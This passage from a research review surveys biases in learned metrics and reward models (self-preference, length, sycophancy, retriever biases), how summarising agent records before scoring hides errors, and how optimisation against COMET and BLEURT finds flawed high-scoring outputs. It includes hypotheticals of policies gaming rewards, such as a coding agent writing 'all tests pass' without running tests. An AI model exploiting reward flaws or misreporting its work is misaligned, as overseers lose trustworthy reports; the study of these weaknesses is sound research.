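| T5-base | −0.392 | −0.389 | −0.362 | −0.226 |

Each of the four scorers ranked its own summaries first. No human ratings show which summaries were best, but at most one scorer can be right, so quality alone can't explain the pattern.

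He and colleagues add that the preference extends to models of a different size in the same family, but their figures support this less firmly. BART-large clearly ranked BART-base second. BART-base and T5-base also ranked a model from their own family second, but by only 0.006 and 0.004, and T5-small scored BART-base's summaries slightly above T5-base's.

They found the same self-preference with GPT-2, using perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is to a model. The smallest GPT-2 model gave its own continuations of Wikipedia paragraphs the lowest perplexity, 21.1, compared with 24.4 for the largest model's. OPT-2.7b, a separate and larger model, ranked the generators in the opposite order. The effect was weaker for a version of BARTScore that compares summaries with a reference, presumably because the score then depends partly on the reference. Without a reference, a reward based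 on a frozen copy of the policy's starting model would mostly favour what the policy already tends to write.

Language-model judges may have a broader preference for machine-written text. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, had nine models with about 1 to 12 billion parameters choose between a human summary and a generated one, each about 100 words long. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and a choice counted only if it was the same both times. The judges rarely chose the human summary. All but the smallest chose the generated one more often when it shared fewer words and phrases with the human one.

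That relationship could also arise without bias. A judge has little basis for choosing between two nearly identical summaries, so it can show a consistent preference only when they differ. People also did not rate the summaries, so the generated ones may sometimes have been better.

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, obtained the opposite result with much stronger judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They excluded each model's verdicts on its own summaries. The judges ranked the human summary above any given model's in 70–95% of cases, and human annotators did so in 66–90%. Annotators found the human summaries more informative and faithful, but those of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 more coherent. The two studies also used different articles and instructions, so it isn't clear that the judges' greater capability removed the bias. The results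 do show that not all language-model judges prefer machine-written summaries.

### Short, early and literal matches

Dense retrievers are encoders that rank documents by similarity to a search query. A similarity-based reward ranks outputs in much the same way, so the retrievers' biases are relevant to rewards.

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, built test documents from Wikipedia articles in which annotators had marked the sentence that states each fact. For every bias they wrote 250 queries, each with two documents that both contained the answer. The retrievers gave higher scores to documents that

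- consisted of the answer sentence alone, rather than that sentence followed by the rest of the article;
- had the answer sentence at the beginning;
- used the same form of a name as the query, such as "NYC" rather than "New York City";
- mentioned the subject of the query more often.

The reported *t*-statistics measure how reliable a difference is but don't directly give its size. For matching names, the retriever Dragon+ had a *t* of 16.62. Dividing by the square root of 250 gives an average difference of 1.05 standard deviations, so the matching name would score higher for roughly 85% of queries if the differences are normally distributed.

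Fayyaz and colleagues attribute the preference for short documents to compression. A single vector has to represent the whole document, so unrelated sentences dilute the part that answers the query. BERTScore's average has the opposite problem, since a longer text makes an error harder to detect, but both problems come from combining many tokens into one score.

The biases become serious when they combine. In one comparison, retrievers chose between two documents. The first named the subject of the query twice and then gave a sentence about it that didn't contain the answer. The second contained the answer, with four sentences from an unrelated article on either side. Six single-vector retrievers chose the second document in 0.4–2.4% of cases. ColBERT, which keeps one vector per token, chose it in 7.6%, and the much larger ReasonIR-8B in 8.0%. Only the second document answers the question,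 though people would probably find it odd too. When the researchers added a sentence with a false answer to the first document, the retrievers still chose that document every time.

A policy rewarded by such an encoder could probably score higher by restating the goal in its original words at the start and writing little else.

### Reward models and their habits

Many developers train a reward model rather than use an encoder's similarity directly. A reward model is a language model adapted to output a single number and trained on preference data, which are pairs of responses with a record of which one people chose. Training usually assumes that people choose response $R_1$ over $R_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(R_1)-r(R_2))$, where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The model can acquire biases from both its pretraining and the recorded choices.

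Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested four reward models on five features of responses: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user (sycophancy) and vagueness. A language model rewrote each response to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result back to the original style. Both versions in each pair were therefore rewrites, so rewriting itself couldn't explain a difference between them. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs.

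The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations, where random choice would give about 50%. They did worst on vagueness and jargon, with disagreement above 50%. They chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists too, so disagreement on lists was only about 15%. These figures may overstate the disagreement somewhat, because the formula counts a tie among the raters as a vote for the plainer version.

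Overall rates can mislead. On sycophancy, the reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, but they disagreed with the majority in 40.6% of individual cases. The study's three language-model judges were more clearly biased, choosing the flattering version roughly 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, mostly on questions with known answers. To test for length bias, they compared a wrong solution to a school maths problem with a correct solution of similar length, and then with a wordier version of the correct one. An older model based on the encoder DeBERTa could hardly tell right from wrong when the lengths were similar, but it often chose the correct solution when that was the longer one. Several newer models chose the wrong solution more often when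 the correct one was wordier. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers and seem to have overcorrected.

Hedging also lowered the reward. The reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Fein and colleagues then had the user suggest a wrong answer to questions that a reward model otherwise got right. The models gave a higher reward for agreeing with the user in 24–63% of cases.

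They also tested whether reward models prefer the styles of particular language models. For each response, they calculated its probability under one language model relative to the median of the nine others in the set, and correlated that with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with some language models. This resembles the self-preference of BART and T5, except that a reward model may also penalise a familiar style.

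### Pretraining or preference data?

An audit of a finished reward model can't show where its bias came from, so Bharadwaj and colleagues examined the preference data that all four of their reward models shared. When only one of two responses used a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and for jargon the figure was 54.4%. On the edited pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. The models may therefore have exaggerated a slight pattern in the data, but a tendency already in the pretrained model would produce similar correlations.

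To separate the base model's influence from that of the preference data, researchers can train different base models on identical preference data. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, after examining ten existing reward models and finding a difference between those based on Llama and those based on Gemma, two families of language models. They had the reward models score every word in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Such questions have no correct answer, so any consistent difference reflects a preference. Models based on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and those based on Gemma to words about relationships, such as "love". The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing.

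The researchers found the same difference in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma themselves assign to these words, both before and after instruction tuning, so it existed before any reward-model training. When the researchers trained reward models from both families with the same data and settings, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant.

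The difference between reward models based on Llama and Gemma shrank with more training data, but mitigating it seemed to require about 100,000 preference pairs. Which of two datasets the pairs came from made little difference. However, reward models based on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. A large gap also remained between two existing reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs, but their training included a term that preserves the base model's abilities, which may have preserved its preferences too.

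The gap can be attributed to the base model as a whole, but this design can't separate the effects of the pretraining text, the architecture and other factors. The experiment also used one-word answers, so the effect on full-length responses is uncertain.

The reverse design keeps the base model and changes the preference data. Fein and colleagues' results include a rough example, two reward models that different developers built on Llama 3.1 8B. One sided with a mistaken user in 31% of cases and the other in 58%. The first model's developer used the same pipeline to train a Qwen-based reward model of the same size, which did so in 24% of cases. The later training therefore seems to have mattered more than the base model for sycophancy, but the evidence is weak because it comes from three models, each tested only on the questions it could answer.

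The two results are compatible. Preference data contain many responses that agree or disagree with a user, but probably few that set love against freedom, so the base model's tendencies on such questions may remain after training. For retrievers, Coelho and colleagues, cited by Fayyaz and colleagues, found that position bias appeared during contrastive pretraining and grew during fine-tuning on search data.

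### How much the corrections help

Researchers have tried to remove these biases by changing the pretrained model, the preference data or the reward model's internal activations. The table gives the main results. For the metrics, "gender difference" is the average absolute difference defined above, and the last column shows the correlation with human ratings of translations. RewardBench and its successor measure how often a reward model ranks the better response first.

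| Correction | Measure of bias | Before | After | Effect on general performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debiased BERT-large in BERTScore | Gender difference | 4.39 | 2.09 | 0.796 to 0.794 |
| Adapters in BERTScore (BERT-base) | Gender difference | 8.73 | 4.21 | 0.796 to 0.794 |
| Adapters in BLEURT (BERT-base) | Gender difference | 29.97 | 10.46 | 0.766 to 0.807 |
| Adapters in BARTScore (BART-base) | Gender difference | 3.67 | 2.35 | 0.775 to 0.767 |
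| Extra preference pairs for reward models | Disagreement with human majority | 39.4% | 32.5% | RewardBench almost unchanged |
| Removing a "length direction" from reward models | Correlation of reward with length | 0.10 | 0.04 | RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3% |

For the debiased BERT in the first row, developers repeated the pretraining on text in which they had swapped gendered words. Training adapters takes less compute. Sun and colleagues inserted these small trainable layers into the pretrained model and left its original parameters unchanged. They trained the adapters on about 400,000 examples to give the same score to two sentences that differ only in gendered words, and on another 400,000 to reproduce the metric's original scores for ordinary sentences.

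The adapters reduced the gender difference by 36–65%, with little loss of agreement with human ratings. Even with adapters, BLEURT had a larger difference than BERTScore had without them. Sun and colleagues tested only gender, and each additional attribute would need its own list of words to swap.

Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected the preference data. They had GPT-4o add an unwanted feature to responses that people had rejected, then trained the reward models further, to rank the original chosen response above the altered one. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. For those two features, the reward models had chosen the exaggerated version no more often than people did, so a correction that always penalised it made them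 choose it too rarely. An audit against human preferences should therefore come before the correction.

Fein and colleagues changed the reward model's activations without retraining it. They averaged the final activations for wordy correct answers, subtracted the average for concise ones, and scaled the result to a vector **p** of length 1. From each new activation **h** they then removed the part that lies along **p**:

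$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \alpha(\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p},$$

where α sets the strength of the correction. The figures in the last row of the table come from choosing among 64 candidate responses to general instructions. On maths problems, the correction reduced the correlation with length from 0.076 to 0.007 and raised the accuracy of the chosen answers slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. Because it doesn't assume that longer answers score higher, it works on reward models that penalise length as well as on those that reward it.

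The right strength varies between models. Fein and colleagues used the same method to make rewards for stated confidence ("low", "medium" or "high") better match whether an answer was correct. At α = 1, the correlation between confidence and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for one reward model but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 for another, apparently because the direction carried real information about correctness in that model. The method didn't work for sycophancy, because removing the direction for agreement with the user couldn't reduce agreement with mistaken users without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other harm.

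## What a summariser removes before scoring

The reward models in these audits read each response in full. A scorer that receives only a summary can't distinguish two responses with identical summaries, as in the earlier example of the missing morphine dose.

### Keeping an error and noticing it

Suppose an agent updates a hospital's records and enters a wrong dose at one of 200 steps. The reward falls only if the summary keeps the wrong dose and the scorer then notices it. If the summariser keeps such errors 60% of the time, and the scorer notices 70% of the ones it receives, the chance of a penalty is

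$$0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.42.$$

Even a perfect scorer would raise this only to 0.6.

That average of 60% could mean that the summariser keeps every kind of error 60% of the time. An output with an error then still earns less on average, so training still discourages it, though more slowly. Or it could mean that the summariser always keeps some kinds of error, such as failed commands, and never keeps others, such as wrong units. Wrong units then don't lower the score, and they will become more common if they come with anything that raises it.

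The summariser can also invent an error, and the policy then loses reward for something it didn't do. Suppose 5% of records contain a real error, and the summariser invents one in 10% of the rest. If the scorer notices 70% of both kinds, about two-thirds of the penalties fall on correct records, because correct records are much more common.

Scoring from a summary can still be better when the record is very long. The scorer might detect only 30% of errors in the full text of such a record, and the summary would raise that to 42%. In a short record it might detect 65% without the summary, and using the summary would make detection worse.

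### When the scorer can't see the fault

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested the limit on a simulated customer-support desk. A scripted agent verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy and checks eligibility. It issues a refund or passes the case to a person, then replies to the customer. Mohammadi made 300 faulty runs by changing a single step in correct runs. In 200 of them the final reply was identical to the original, for example when the agent issued a refund without checking eligibility.

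One judge, a language model with 14 billion parameters, read only the customer's request and the final reply. This input is cruder than a summary, but it can omit faults in the same way. The judge flagged between 34% and 76% of these 200 faulty runs, depending on the type of fault, but it flagged the original correct runs just as often. In all 151 pairs for which it judged both versions, it gave the same verdict, confidence and explanation. The apparent detection came entirely from its tendency to flag certain kinds of request.

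The same model flagged all 200 faults and none of 100 correct runs when it read every step and had instructions to check each one. The instructions also mattered, because the gap between its flag rates for faulty and correct runs fell from 100 to 69 percentage points when it saw every step but had to assess only the reply.

Even with a full record, grading was sometimes poor. Some of the agent's replies contained an invented promise, in one of four wordings. The step-checking judge caught every case of one wording but only one of the 42 cases that used the other three. A smaller model with 8 billion parameters wrongly flagged every correct run. The planted faults may also have been easier to find than natural ones, since in 75 of the 200 runs the unchanged reply contradicted the refund amount in the record.

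### Why developers shorten the record

Long inputs can make language models less accurate even when the extra text is irrelevant. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (Cao and Xie, 2026) tested a small reasoning model on 64 unrelated multiplication problems in one prompt. The model answered 46.9% correctly overall but fewer than 5% of the last few. Cutting its earlier work down to the last 256 tokens at regular intervals raised its accuracy to 74.0%. A model that grades a long record may have the same difficulty, though the experiment tested only problem solving.

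*What and When to Distill* (2026) describes raw agent records as long, noisy and hard to align token by token, and replaces them with a short diagnosis when training an agent. Other systems drop material without summarising it. The baseline judge in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reads the list of phone actions and 48 evenly spaced screenshots. If a run has 192 screenshots, an error visible in only one of them has a three-in-four chance of being left out.

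### A running summary of a web search

Lee, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *PRInTS*, built a scorer for agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. One model with 4 billion parameters does both the scoring and the summarising:

1. The agent proposes four possible next steps, each with its reasoning and a tool call such as a search.
2. For each proposal, the scorer reads the question, the current summary, the latest tool result and the proposed step. It writes an analysis and gives a score from −4 to 4.
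3. The agent takes the step with the highest score.
4. The model writes a new summary from the old one, the latest tool result and the step taken.

The score is an estimate of how much the step improves the chance of a correct final answer. To create training examples, the researchers had an agent finish the task *M* = 8 times from each point. If $m_t$ is the share of correct answers after step *t*, the target score is

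$$g_t = (m_t - m_{t-1}) \times \frac{M}{2}.$$

A step that raises the success rate from four in eight to seven in eight therefore gets +1.5.

Each summary is based on the previous one, so a fact lost at step 5 stays missing unless a later step repeats it. If each update has a 95% chance of keeping a detail, the detail has a 36% chance of surviving 20 updates. The agent still has the full history, so the scorer might also mark down a step that relies on a fact the summary has lost.

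Even so, the summary worked better than the full history. Lee and colleagues gave the scorer different kinds of context and measured the share of questions that an agent based on Qwen3-32B answered correctly. FRAMES and GAIA are sets of questions that require gathering information from several sources:

| Context for the scorer | FRAMES | GAIA level 1 | GAIA level 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
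| No scorer | 49.3 | 35.1 | 23.7 | 36.0 |
| Full history | 55.7 | 38.5 | 24.4 | 39.5 |
| Last four steps | 57.0 | 37.6 | 25.0 | 39.9 |
| Last two steps | 61.0 | 44.5 | 26.9 | 44.1 |
| Last step | 56.3 | 44.5 | 25.7 | 42.2 |
| Summary by a separate, larger model | 54.7 | 44.5 | 29.5 | 42.9 |
| Summary by PRInTS itself | 58.7 | 49.6 | 33.3 | 47.2 |

The summary beat the full history by 7.7 points on average. Showing the scorer only the last two steps, with no summary, achieved more than half of that gain and was the best option on FRAMES. Some of the benefit therefore comes from removing clutter rather than from the summary's content. If the scorer was trained only on summaries, its unfamiliarity with full histories could explain another part of the gap. GAIA has only 103 questions across all its levels, so differences of a few points there are uncertain.

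The separate summariser was Qwen3-32B, which had also written the summaries PRInTS learned to imitate. Pairing it with a scorer not trained to summarise nevertheless led to worse results. Lee and colleagues suggest that learning to summarise also teaches the model which facts matter for scoring.

These results are compatible with Mohammadi's. His support runs had only about six short steps, which a capable judge could read in full, whereas a search history can contain many long tool results. But final accuracy doesn't show which errors the scorer missed because the summary left them out. PRInTS also learned to summarise by imitation, so its training never tested whether a summary matched the record.

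On GAIA level 2, accuracy rose by 8.9 points when PRInTS chose among eight candidate steps, but it declined when PRInTS chose among 16. Lee and colleagues explain that a larger pool contains more steps that only look informative. The agent then passed over correct final answers and kept searching until it reached its step limit. They leave the use of PRInTS as a training reward to future work.

### Captions of what an agent did

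In ELLM, the summariser describes a single action. Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, designed it to encourage useful exploration in games where the agent has no other reward. In Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, a program first describes the agent's surroundings in words, and a language model suggests goals such as chopping down a tree. After the agent acts, a captioner describes what changed. An encoder, Sentence-BERT, then embeds the caption *c* and each suggested goal $g_i$, and the reward is

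$$r = \begin{cases}\max_i \cos(E(c),E(g_i)) & \text{if this exceeds a threshold } T,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The agent gets a reward for each goal only once per episode, because otherwise it could repeat an easy one.

The encoder scores the caption without any access to the game itself. If the caption is "the agent placed a table", the reward is the same whether the table is useful or blocks the only exit. If the captioner wrongly outputs "the agent chopped down a tree", the caption will closely match the goal and the agent will get a false positive reward.

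In most of the experiments, the captions came directly from the game's internal state, so they were accurate. Agents trained with them unlocked about six achievements per episode. Methods that rewarded only novelty unlocked fewer than three, and a version with exact rewards unlocked nine. Du and colleagues then replaced this captioner with a model trained on 847 human and 900 synthetic captions. It rarely missed a goal the agent had achieved, but its false positive rate was "rather high". The agents performed worse with it but still did fairly well in three training runs.

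That result probably overstates how well ELLM tolerates a bad captioner. The researchers used the learned captioner only for actions that had succeeded in the game, so failed attempts could not earn rewards. A household robot would have no game to check whether its actions had succeeded.

False positives do more damage when goals are rare. Suppose an agent achieves a goal in 1% of its steps, and the captioner reports 95% of these successes but also reports a success in 5% of the other steps. About 84% of the reported successes would be false. The limit of one reward per goal doesn't solve this, since the first reported success could easily be false.

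ELLM's captioner describes an event without judging it. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) does the same for coding agents. Its summariser lists the goal, the files explored and the edits made, and is instructed not to infer whether the work is correct. An encoder turns that summary into a vector, which is used to predict benchmark scores rather than as a reward. *What and When to Distill* instead requires the summary's first sentence to state whether the attempt succeeded. A scorer that reads such a summary may largely repeat the summariser's verdict.

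### How often summaries omit or change things

The evidence on how often this happens comes from studies of summaries in general. None of them used the summaries to compute a reward, so they indicate which faults to expect but not how much a policy would gain from those faults.

Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL-SUMMER*, had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, summarise 192 conversations between people and an AI assistant. The instructions asked for faithful summaries with all necessary details. Two annotators then checked each summary for ten types of error. Of the summaries,

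- 29.7% left out at least one whole turn of the conversation, other than greetings;
- 73.4% left out some detail, which is a standard that few summaries could meet;
- 70.3% contained at least one "hallucination", a broad category that includes swapped speakers and changed meanings as well as invented statements;
- 20.8% presented something that a speaker had said as a fact.

The summaries most often left out turns from the middle of the conversation. Those turns may have been less important, so position isn't necessarily the cause. If summaries of agent records do the same, an error halfway through a task would be less likely to reach the scorer than one at the end. Invented statements were most common at the end of a summary.

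Summarising an agent's statements as facts is an especially serious fault when the summary is used to grade the agent. In one example from the research, the assistant says that it is looking up a recipe, and the summary reports that it began looking one up, though nothing in the conversation confirms this. Similarly, if a coding agent writes "all tests pass" without running any, the summary could say that the tests passed. A scorer that sees only this summary would reward the agent as if it had run the tests and they had passed.

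None of the summaries contained assumptions about a speaker's gender or race, but the speakers were labelled only "Human" and "Assistant". Ramnath and colleagues had seen such assumptions when they took a preliminary look at other collections of conversations, so the result is weak evidence that summaries of real people's records would be free of them. The conversations were also short, with 4 to 20 turns.

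Summaries of research often make conclusions broader. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it

- described a whole category without a quantity, such as "parental warmth is protective";
- reported a result in the present tense;
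- recommended an action.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained such a conclusion. The table shows how many of the summaries did, with a plain request for a summary and with a request to avoid inaccuracies:

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
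| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made generalised conclusions more common for every model tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Lowering the temperature, which controls randomness, from 0.7 to 0 reduced the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%. For full medical articles, the odds were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in experts' summaries.

A change of tense can be harmless, and Peters and Chin-Yee didn't judge whether the summaries' broader conclusions were justified. But overgeneralising would matter if a policy learned to write research reports from a reward based on summaries of them. The summariser could turn both "The drug reduced pain in 50 of the 80 participants" and "The drug reduces pain" into "The drug reduces pain", and the more precise report would then score no higher. If the scorer checked the summary against the trial data, it might even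 penalise the precise report for the summariser's exaggeration.

Newer models still have some of these weaknesses. Liu and colleagues found that human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than the models' summaries on five-point scales for informativeness and faithfulness. The human summaries were also shorter relative to the source, so a lack of space can't explain the models' omissions. Automatic fact-checking against outside sources also favoured the human summaries, by 0.04 to 0.13. Judges may prefer machine-written summaries, but this matters less when outputs are summarised before scoring, because the same summariser summarises all the outputs being compared.

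### Training a summariser to preserve the record

Two methods from 2026 train summarisers according to what their summaries preserve, without using summaries written by people or stronger models. Both are meant to help an agent continue a long task, and neither tests the summaries as input for a reward.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SumOne*, reward a summary if another model can use it to reconstruct the original. They divide an agent's history into blocks of about 512 tokens and hide half of them. A frozen model then tries to rewrite the hidden blocks from the summary and the remaining text. A language-model judge estimates what share of each hidden block the model recovered, $r_i$, and what share of the rewritten text is correct, $p_i$. With *n* hidden blocks, the reward for summary *S* is

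$$R(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i+p_i) - \lambda\frac{|S|}{L_{\max}}.$$

The last term penalises length. The value of $p_i$ falls when the rewritten text contains something false, so the reward discourages invention as well as omission. The researchers used GRPO to train SumOne, a summariser with 2 billion parameters, on about 5,000 examples.

The table compares ways of managing the history of one agent on web searches and on software tasks. The search score is F1, and costs are per task:

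| History available to the agent | Search score | Search cost | Software tasks solved | Software cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.52 | $0.170 | 63% | $0.286 |
| Recent part only | 0.16 | $0.047 | 46% | $0.097 |
| Summary by the agent itself | 0.44 | $0.044 | 56% | $0.082 |
| Summary by the 2B model before training | 0.29 | $0.031 | 51% | $0.073 |
| Summary by SumOne | 0.48 | $0.038 | 59% | $0.071 |

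SumOne cut costs by at least three-quarters but lost four points on each test. Its advantage over the agent's own summaries shrank to a point or less when the same agent ran in two other software frameworks.

The loss was much larger on LongMemEval-S, which tests memory of earlier conversations. The score fell from 0.77 with the full history to 0.47 with SumOne's summaries, and from 0.86 to 0.43 on questions about information that had changed over time. An agent can often complete a task without every detail, but a grader may need one that the summary left out.

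The reward for SumOne also has the averaging problem described earlier for BERTScore. A history of 32,768 tokens has 64 blocks, 32 of them hidden. If one hidden block contains 20 facts and the summary causes a single wrong number, $r_i$ and $p_i$ each fall by about 0.05, but the total reward falls by only about 0.003 out of a maximum of 2. Leaving out the number to save space might well increase the total reward.

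Cao and Xie instead test whether a model would continue in the same way from the summary as from the full text. They take the first 4,096 tokens of a model's reasoning, sample several continuations and save them. A summariser then condenses the reasoning, keeping the last 128 tokens unchanged. For each token $y_i$ of a saved continuation, they calculate

$$\Delta_i = \log p(y_i \mid \text{summary}, y_{<i}) - \log p(y_i \mid \text{full text}, y_{<i}).$$

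If the next token has a probability of 0.8 given the full text and 0.2 given the summary, $\Delta_i$ is −1.39. The reward is a weighted average of these differences, with positive ones set to zero so that they can't offset negative ones.

The next few words of a text depend mostly on the few just before them, so a summariser could score well by copying the end of the text. Cao and Xie therefore give more weight to tokens that are easier to predict from the full text than from its ending alone, since earlier information matters for these tokens.

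In the multiplication test, accuracy was 82.2% with the trained summariser, 72.9% with the same summariser before training, and 87.5% with a rule that stated exactly which problems were finished. Training increased the share of summaries that stated which problems were done from 51.8% to 90.0%. On competition mathematics and logic puzzles, the method beat ordinary reasoning and the untrained summariser in all nine comparisons with a budget of 32,000 tokens. The largest gains were 7.7 points over ordinary reasoning and 12 points over the untrained summariser.

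However, a grader may need information that a model doesn't need to continue the task. Once a support agent has issued a refund, the next step is to reply, whether or not it checked eligibility. A summary that doesn't mention that the check was skipped may leave the continuation unchanged and get full marks under Cao and Xie's method. Reconstruction is safer here because it covers past events even if they no longer affect what comes next.

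Rewarding only the final result gives even less protection against errors in summaries. In *ReSum*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) train a model to summarise its own reasoning as it works, with a reward for a correct answer and a small bonus for summarising. Accuracy averaged about four points higher than with ordinary GRPO, and the reasoning was 18.6% shorter. But a summary that misstates the earlier reasoning still gets the full reward if the answer is correct.

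A more direct approach for grading would be to train the summariser to preserve the scorer's verdict. Developers could plant errors in records short enough for the scorer to read in full, then reward the summariser when the summary of each record, whether correct or faulty, gets the same score as the record itself. The scorer would still miss any errors it misses in the full records, and the training might not work for records many times longer. Developers could instead ask specific questions about the full record, which avoids relying on one general summary.

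## Training and selecting text to raise the score

Most of the tests described so far use texts that somebody has written, collected or edited. Optimisation instead searches for texts that raise the score, and it can find outputs that no translator or test designer would think of writing. A metric can therefore do well on every fixed test set and still give its highest scores to bad outputs.

Selection inflates scores even if a metric's errors are random. In an earlier example, the quality of a model's outputs had a standard deviation of 3 points and the metric's noise had one of 6. Suppose the model writes 100 translations and a program keeps the one with the highest score. If quality and noise are normally distributed, the chosen translation scores about 17 points above average, but its quality is only about 3.4 points above average, and the rest of the gain is noise. Quality still improves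 here, but if the metric's errors follow a pattern, for instance because it overrates fluent sentences with wrong numbers, selection can make the translations worse.

Training also produces rare failures that a test set can miss. Suppose one output in 10,000 is bad but scores extremely well. A test set of 1,000 outputs has about a 10% chance of containing one. Training with eight outputs for each of 10,000 prompts would produce about eight, and rewarding them would make such outputs more common.

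A rise in the optimised score is weak evidence that the outputs have improved, because the score rises whether or not they do. A better test is to score the outputs with a judge that was not used in the optimisation and doesn't share the reward model's weaknesses.

### Wrong numbers and names under COMET

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, which keeps the sample that scores best against the others, is a simple way to search for a metric's weaknesses. *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2022) applied it to COMET. Amrhein and Sennrich trained two models to translate between German and English, drew 100 samples for each of about 1,000 news sentences per direction, and used different metrics to choose among them.

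One German sentence says that a musician named Green left his band in 1970. Selecting a translation with chrF++, a metric that counts shared words and characters, gave "Already three years after the foundation, Green left the band in 1970". Selecting with COMET gave "Three years after the creation, Green left the band in 1980", which reads slightly better but has the wrong year. For the errors of this kind that the researchers noticed, most of the 100 sampled translations had the right number or name.

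They then compared the numbers in each chosen translation with those in the source, and people's names with those in the reference. The table gives the F1 scores, in per cent. Beam search, the usual method at the time, searches for a translation with a high probability under the model and uses no metric. One version of COMET was trained on general quality ratings and the other on errors marked by annotators.

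| Method of choosing | Numbers, German–English | Numbers, English–German | Names, German–English | Names, English–German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 95.9 | 95.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| BLEU | 93.9 | 91.4 | 65.1 | 62.5 |
| chrF++ | 91.2 | 93.4 | 67.6 | 62.4 |
| COMET (quality ratings) | 90.3 | 89.1 | 65.3 | 54.2 |
| COMET (marked errors) | 82.4 | 77.1 | 58.2 | 53.3 |
| COMET (quality ratings), retrained | 92.7 | 90.2 | 66.5 | 60.5 |

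The automatic comparison counts some correct translations as errors, such as "15:00" for "3 pm", so Amrhein and Sennrich checked every mismatched number by hand. They found real errors in 4.4% of numbers with BLEU, 4.6% with chrF++, 7.2% with the first COMET model and 16.6% with the second. The second model's result is surprising because it was trained on marked errors, and annotators should penalise a wrong number. The evidence for names is more mixed, since the first COMET model did about as well as BLEU from German to English.

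To measure how errors affect the score, they altered correct translations and recorded the change in the average COMET score against the 100 samples. Changing a number lowered the score by 0.037 on average, and changing a name lowered it by 0.068. The same kinds of change to an ordinary noun lowered it by 0.232. The mean absolute difference in score between two correct human translations of the same sentence was 0.111, three times the average drop from a wrong number.

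COMET was more sensitive to errors when the researchers compared the altered texts with human references instead of samples. But a noun error still lowered the score about five times as much as a number error, so the poor quality of the samples doesn't explain COMET's low sensitivity to number errors.

In a 2021 WMT test, COMET mostly scored a correct human translation higher than one with swapped numbers, which suggested that it handled numbers well. Amrhein and Sennrich point out that real candidates seldom differ in only one respect. A sample with a wrong year can still get the highest score if it is better in some other way, and there are many chances for this to happen when selecting from 100 samples.

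They also tried to repair COMET. They altered numbers and names in about 61,000 translations, lowered the human scores for these by a fixed penalty, and retrained the metric on them together with about 640,000 original examples. With the largest penalty, several kinds of number and name errors lowered the retrained metric's score more than noun errors did, although a single substituted digit still lowered it much less. When used to choose translations, the retrained metric ranked between BLEU and chrF++ from German to English and below both in the other direction.

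Retraining changed COMET's system-level correlation with human ratings by no more than 0.006. A developer who looked only at that correlation would have missed both the flaw and its partial repair. Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that COMET's encoder learned very similar representations for different numbers during pretraining, and that later training can't easily undo this.

These results are from early versions of COMET, one language pair and a modest translation model, so the error rates are weak evidence about current systems. The method is still useful, and the experiment shows that a metric's tolerance for errors matters more when a program searches for high scores. Beam search, which doesn't use COMET, made the fewest errors with numbers.

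### Universal translations

MBR decoding can choose only among texts that the model already writes. Training can change what it writes, and in 2023 this led to a much more extreme failure. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, first trained ordinary translation models and then trained them further to raise one metric at a time. They used minimum risk training, an older method that, like GRPO, compares several outputs for each input. It minimises

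$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \sum_{(x,y)}\;\sum_{\hat y \in \mathcal{Y}(x)} P(\hat y \mid x;\theta)\,\Delta(\hat y, y),$$

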